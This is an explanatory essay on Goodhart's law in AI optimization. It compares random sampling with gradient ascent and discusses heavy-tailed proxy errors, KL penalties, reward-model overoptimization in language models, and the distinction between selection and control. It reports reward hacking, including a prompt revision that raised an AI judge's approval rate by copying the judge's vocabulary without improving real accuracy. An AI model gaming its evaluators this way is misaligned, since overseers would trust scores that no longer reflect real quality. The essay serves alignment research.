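The circle example doesn't show that gradient ascent does worse than random sampling. If the starting points are spread evenly over the circle, y averages zero at every value of x, and climbing in x favours neither positive nor negative y. Both methods therefore have the same average total at the same x. A search that starts at the best point and moves along the edge to x = 1.3 ends with a total of about 1.86. That is lower than its starting total but higher than 1.3, the average for random points with the same x. Wentworth acknowledged in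 his answer that his model didn't yet settle Garrabrant's question.

Manheim objected to the way such models pick the proxy. He had simulated random causal networks, choosing as the proxy whichever quantity correlated best with the goal, and hadn't found the simulations very useful. He said that people have some grasp of cause and effect and don't just pick metrics that happen to correlate with their goal, but that they make particular mistakes about causes or overlook ways to game the metric. He added that he hadn't been thinking about gradient descent and might be missing Wentworth's point. His objection is weaker against the Pareto argument, which doesn't depend on how anyone chose the proxy, but it still matters for predicting which trade-offs a real metric will miss.

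### Heavy-tailed error

Maxwell and Wentworth were too optimistic about unrelated error, because it can have a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a proxy that is the true value plus independent error. They proved that if the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value falls back to what it was without selection as one selects for higher and higher proxy scores. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit.

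For instance, suppose the true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². The average true value is about 0.84 among options that score above 3, 0.21 among those above 10, and 0.02 among those above 100. If the error were normal with the same spread as the true value, options that score above 10 would have an average true value of about 5.

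Random sampling, the method Garrabrant trusted more, fails in this case, and the error is unrelated to the true value. Local search may well do better at high scores, because sampling's results there are no better than an average draw.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings on one of the reward models. The language model would produce the best string found about once in 10^582 attempts, yet its score was only modestly high. Local search therefore found strings that sampling never would, but their errors were not enormous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and later reward models could differ.

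Developers often try to contain such errors by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when scores have a heavy tail. A model can produce outputs that score above some huge number t with a probability of only c/t. That adds about c to its average score, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits how much a model can gain from extremely rare outputs. For a broad class of tails, limiting this divergence also limits the average score, but it doesn't ensure that the true value improves.

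The reassuring result for light-tailed errors requires the error to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. They warn that weaker assumptions often aren't enough, even when they seem to be. Suppose the true value is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 for options whose true value lies between −1 and 1, but zero for all others. The proxy is then exactly right about the best options, but nearly all of the highest scorers are mediocre options with large errors. Their average true value never gets beyond about 1, however hard one selects. If the error had the same variance of 4 for every option, the average would keep rising, staying at a fifth of the proxy score.

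Dependence between the error and the true value can also make optimization harmful instead of useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the useless case weak Goodhart and the harmful case strong Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes two cases without assuming independence. In the first, the true value and the error are jointly normal. If the true value varies more than the error, it keeps rising with the proxy, whatever the correlation between them. In the second, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true value is smallest, so selecting for the proxy drives the true value towards zero, its minimum. With one choice of parameters, the true value averages 1 across all options but about 1/10,000 among those with a proxy score above 100. Oddly, a lighter tail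 makes the true value fall faster in this example, so the weight of the tail isn't enough to predict the effect of selection when the error depends on the true value.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a policy conclusion from such results in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Developers don't know the distribution of their proxy's errors, so they can't tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm, and the paper argues for a principled limit on how far anyone optimizes general-purpose AI. Maier and colleagues also think it plausible that strong Goodhart is the default, but the theorems show only that it happens under particular kinds of error, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed no clear sign of heavy tails. Somebody would also have to set the limit without knowing where the errors are, which is the difficulty Demski and Garrabrant saw in quantilization.

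## How much optimization was done, and of what kind

Limiting optimization, or comparing two kinds of it fairly, requires a way to measure how much took place. Rohin Shah's reply to Garrabrant, in the Alignment Newsletter, depends on such a measure. Shah doubted that gradient descent and random search differ much, and he expected Goodhart's law to affect both about equally if "optimization power" were held fixed. He expected one method to win in any given experiment, for reasons peculiar to that experiment, but no clear winner on average. He took the reversal in Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's results as weak evidence for this, because a fairly minor change had produced it.

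Shah expected gradient descent to do more damage than random search in practice, because it is much more powerful. Matching it would take an astronomically large random search, which he found hard to imagine. He also expected gradient descent to perform better, since random search would fit the proxy too poorly to be much use. He therefore shared Garrabrant's worry about local search but attributed the danger to the amount of optimization.

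An average over experiments means little unless the set of experiments is specified. Which method does better in Maxwell's model depends on how steep the proxy's error is, so Shah's prediction amounts to a guess that steep and gentle errors are about equally common.

### Bits and nats

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed in 2008 to measure optimization by the size of the target that a process hits. His measure is the number of times the set of possible outcomes must be halved to reach the fraction that are at least as good as the actual outcome. If that fraction is 1/1,024, the process has done 10 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky has kept the idea of an improbable target. *Optimization*, a GreaterWrong reference page he last edited in May 2026, describes an optimization process as one that moves the world into otherwise improbable states by searching for plans predicted to reach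 them.

Nobody can compute the measure for the whole world, but one can estimate it in Garrabrant's experiment. The possibilities there are draws from μ, and the proxy ranks them. A point with proxy score u then represents

bits = −log₂ P(U(x) ≥ u), for x drawn from μ.

This number depends only on the proxy score u, so two points with the same score represent the same number of bits, however the search reached them. The equal-proxy comparison therefore already holds optimization power fixed in Yudkowsky's sense, and Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen tested Shah's claim directly. Their two results went in opposite directions, so they can't settle the claim, which is about an average.

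KL divergence, which Kwa and colleagues studied as a penalty, describes a whole distribution of outputs instead of a single one. If π₀ is the distribution before optimization and π the distribution after it, then

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) for x drawn from π.

OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, uses KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization. If someone draws samples until one lands in a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance that a single draw lands there. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the top 1/1,024 of draws, the KL divergence is 6.93 nats, or 10 bits, which agrees with Yudkowsky's measure.

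Best-of-1,024 comes out lower. Let r be a candidate's rank on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Ordinary draws are spread evenly over this scale, while the winner of n draws has density n·r^(n−1). The average of ln r among winners is −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,024 this is 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits. It falls short of 10 bits because the best of 1,024 draws misses the top 1/1,024 of the distribution about 37% of the time. Garrabrant used the two pictures of sampling interchangeably, which does little harm, since the gap between them never reaches 1.44 bits. (The formula is exact only if no output can come up twice. A language model with one possible answer would give that answer however many samples anyone took, and the KL divergence would be zero.)

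For methods that change the model itself, KL divergence and bits of optimization can differ far more. Suppose a language model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and neither the proxy nor the true value depends on which. If training happens to make the model always open with "Sure", that adds 1 bit of KL divergence. Ten independent accidental changes like this add 10 bits, as much as keeping only the top 1/1,024 of answers, without improving the proxy or the true value.

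### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

The best-known measurements of both methods on language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as the true value. They used this model to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

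They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways, best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. Sampling alone was therefore enough to make the gold score fall, given enough samples and a weak enough proxy.

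With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. With a larger β, the gains run out sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

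Per nat of KL divergence, reinforcement learning both improved and damaged the gold score more slowly than best-of-n did. This doesn't show that it is the gentler optimizer, because Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing methods. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, and roughly with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning. Some changes to a model increase it without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter the model's behaviour a great deal.

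When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher. Best-of-n's winners are no different from ordinary draws with the same score, so its curve can stand for random sampling, and the similarity gives Shah's view some support. But the plot shows averages over all of a method's answers, while Garrabrant wanted to compare individual answers with equal scores. Two methods could agree at every individual score and still have different averages if one produced a wider spread of scores.

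Shah's practical point also holds up. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically take reinforcement learning to about 10 nats before performance on the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per answer to reach 10 nats, and about 1.3 billion to reach 20. Sampling can compete when the amount of optimization is small. In WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions with a web browser, best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning, though perhaps partly because the system visited many more websites over 64 attempts.

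Reinforcement learning is an imperfect stand-in for gradient ascent. The training algorithm receives a score for each sampled answer, but no information about how the score would change if the words changed slightly. It therefore can't follow the reward model's gradient towards an adversarial example, the kind of failure that worried Garrabrant. If we treat the language model's weights as the candidate instead of the text, reinforcement learning is a noisy form of gradient ascent on the average score, but best-of-n no longer corresponds to random sampling, because nobody draws the weights at random. Either way, Gao and colleagues didn't compare exactly the two methods Garrabrant asked about. Kwa and colleagues used gradients to search for high-scoring strings, which was closer to what he meant by local search.

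### Training, selection and prompting

Developers now also optimize the standing instructions in a model's prompt, which they or another model revise until the scores improve. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares this with training and best-of-n, using mathematics and a small worked example instead of new experiments on language models. Wahi shows that for all three methods, if the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, moving the model by a KL divergence of d nats changes the average error by at most M√(d/2).

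The bound is uninformative from 2 nats onward, because it reaches M there and the average of a quantity that varies by at most M can never change by more than M. In the continuous case, best-of-20 already exceeds 2 nats. A developer also cannot apply the bound by limiting how much of a prompt may change, because a single line can alter behaviour a great deal. Wahi reports that one prompt revision in a production system raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed.

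The worked example has five possible outputs and two alternative proxies.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs. A flexible optimizer that stands in for training raises the average true value from 0.31 to about 0.67 under this proxy, then lowers it to 0.40. Best-of-n raises it to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows to 4,096. A more restricted method, which stands in for prompting, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate entirely on output e. Proxy B overrates the most common output, and under it the flexible optimizer and best-of-n lower the true value from the start. The restricted method does no better, ending at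 about 0.04. Restricting a method therefore helps only if it keeps the method from reaching the proxy's worst errors.

Under proxy A, best-of-n ends up much worse than training only because Wahi optimized harder with it. By the same formulas, best-of-50 has an average proxy score of 0.92 and an average true value of 0.40, almost exactly matching the flexible optimizer at its strongest setting. Shah would predict this, but each proxy score in the example corresponds to only one output, so the two methods had little room to differ at equal scores.

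### Selection and control

Wahi and Gao et al. ask how far optimization has gone. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski argues that people use the word "optimization" for two different kinds of thing.

A selection process constructs an option, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. It can try any option, one attempt doesn't affect how good another is, and only the final output matters. A control process steers along a single path, as a heat-seeking missile does. It gets full feedback on only one outcome, and every decision affects the result and the choices that remain.

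The distinction affects how one measures optimization. For a selection process, Yudkowsky's question has a fairly objective answer, because the options are explicit and one can compare the output with a randomly chosen option. A missile takes only one path, so one has to decide what else could have happened, and what an unoptimized missile would have done, before saying how small its target was.

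Random sampling is clearly selection. Demski also treated local search as selection, but with a controller inside, although it resembles control because it moves along a path. All the options stay available, and the search just considers only small modifications of the last one. The controller chooses what to evaluate next. Each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered, so each choice affects how quickly the search finds a good option.

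Demski tried several ways to define the boundary between selection and control exactly and found exceptions to each. In the most promising one, only the end result matters for selection, while each outcome along the way matters for control. A developer is happy to run gradient descent for millions of steps before a network does anything useful, but would hesitate to run it on a live website, where a bad step affects real users. Evolution is an exception, because Demski counted it as selection although it seems to work "live". One commenter replied that evolution is a poor example of selection, since it makes only local changes and an organism's fitness depends on what evolved earlier. At the end of the post, Demski was still somewhat confused about the distinction.

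David Manheim took up the distinction between selection and control in a four-part series that summer. In *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, Manheim (2019) placed gradient descent somewhere between them. It moves through the space of options, as a controller does, but in almost all applications people use it to select. He also found Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power hard to apply to gradient descent, which examines a small region in fine detail and never ranks the rest, so it can miss a distant region with far better outcomes. A coarser search that finds the better region is clearly more powerful, but Manheim did not know how to express that in terms of a ranking over states.

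A commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggested measuring how much training narrows the distribution of a network's weights. Manheim answered that that measure isn't comparable with Yudkowsky's, which is based on how outcomes rank. As the "Sure" and "Certainly" example shows, a distribution can narrow a great deal without the outcomes getting any better.

In the same discussion, Demski wrote that Yudkowsky's definition still basically makes sense as a measure of optimization power, but that the model behind it, optimization as random search, does not. He added that he would probably have a better measure if he understood what was really going on. If a design found by gradient ascent scores as high as the best of 2^40 random designs, it is fair to credit the search with about 40 bits. But because gradient ascent isn't random search, this doesn't imply that the design is as good as a typical random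 design with that score.

Manheim thought that extreme proxy scores and extreme inputs were signs of over-optimization. He didn't think a long search alone was a sign, since the problem might just be hard or the search inefficient. John Maxwell asked how this fit with early stopping, the practice of ending training before the error has finished falling, and Demski thought this was a good point. Gao and colleagues later found that a penalty on KL divergence affected the gold score in much the same way as early stopping. So the length of a search matters for a given method and problem, even if it is useless for comparing different methods or problems.

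Some failures need very little optimization. In Manheim's example of causal Goodhart, someone who wants to fill a cup moves it right next to a wall to catch more water, and the cup hits the wall and breaks. No measure of optimization power would have given much warning of this.

### Whether Goodhart's law applies to control

Another commenter on Manheim's series suggested that Goodhart's law applies only to selection, except perhaps in the causal case. A selection process gets direct feedback from some function, which people can compare with what they wanted. Observers infer a controller's goal from where it steers, so there may be no separate proxy to compare with the goal. If a controller does contain an explicit objective, it probably uses the objective to plan, and planning is selection. The commenter endorsed this argument only weakly and soon partly withdrew it, concluding that the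 four types of Goodhart effect can apply to controllers, but in a more complicated way.

Garrabrant's question still applies under either version, because random sampling and gradient ascent are both selection overall. Mistakes matter more when someone runs the search on the world itself instead of on a model of it. An engineer who follows a misleading slope in a simulation can discard the design, but a city that rebuilds its roads one step at a time to improve a traffic score has to live with the effects of every change.

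Demski went further in August 2020, in comments on *nostalgebraist* (Kaj Sotala, 2020), a post about the difficulty of writing down one's true goal. He questioned how much of machine learning is optimization and how much is only "optimization-like". The aim of machine learning is to do well on new data, but people can only supply proxies for that, and researchers deliberately soften the optimization to get there. He thought people should break the concept of optimization into more careful ones, and that selection and control were a start but not a complete list. He also noted that guess-and-check search has no real feedback loop, because finding one improvement doesn't help it find another.

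*Optimisation* (2026) draws a related distinction between behaviour guided by predictions about how to achieve an outcome and behaviour selected because it achieves that outcome. Random sampling uses only selection, while gradient ascent also makes a prediction at every step, using the slope at the current point to estimate nearby proxy scores.
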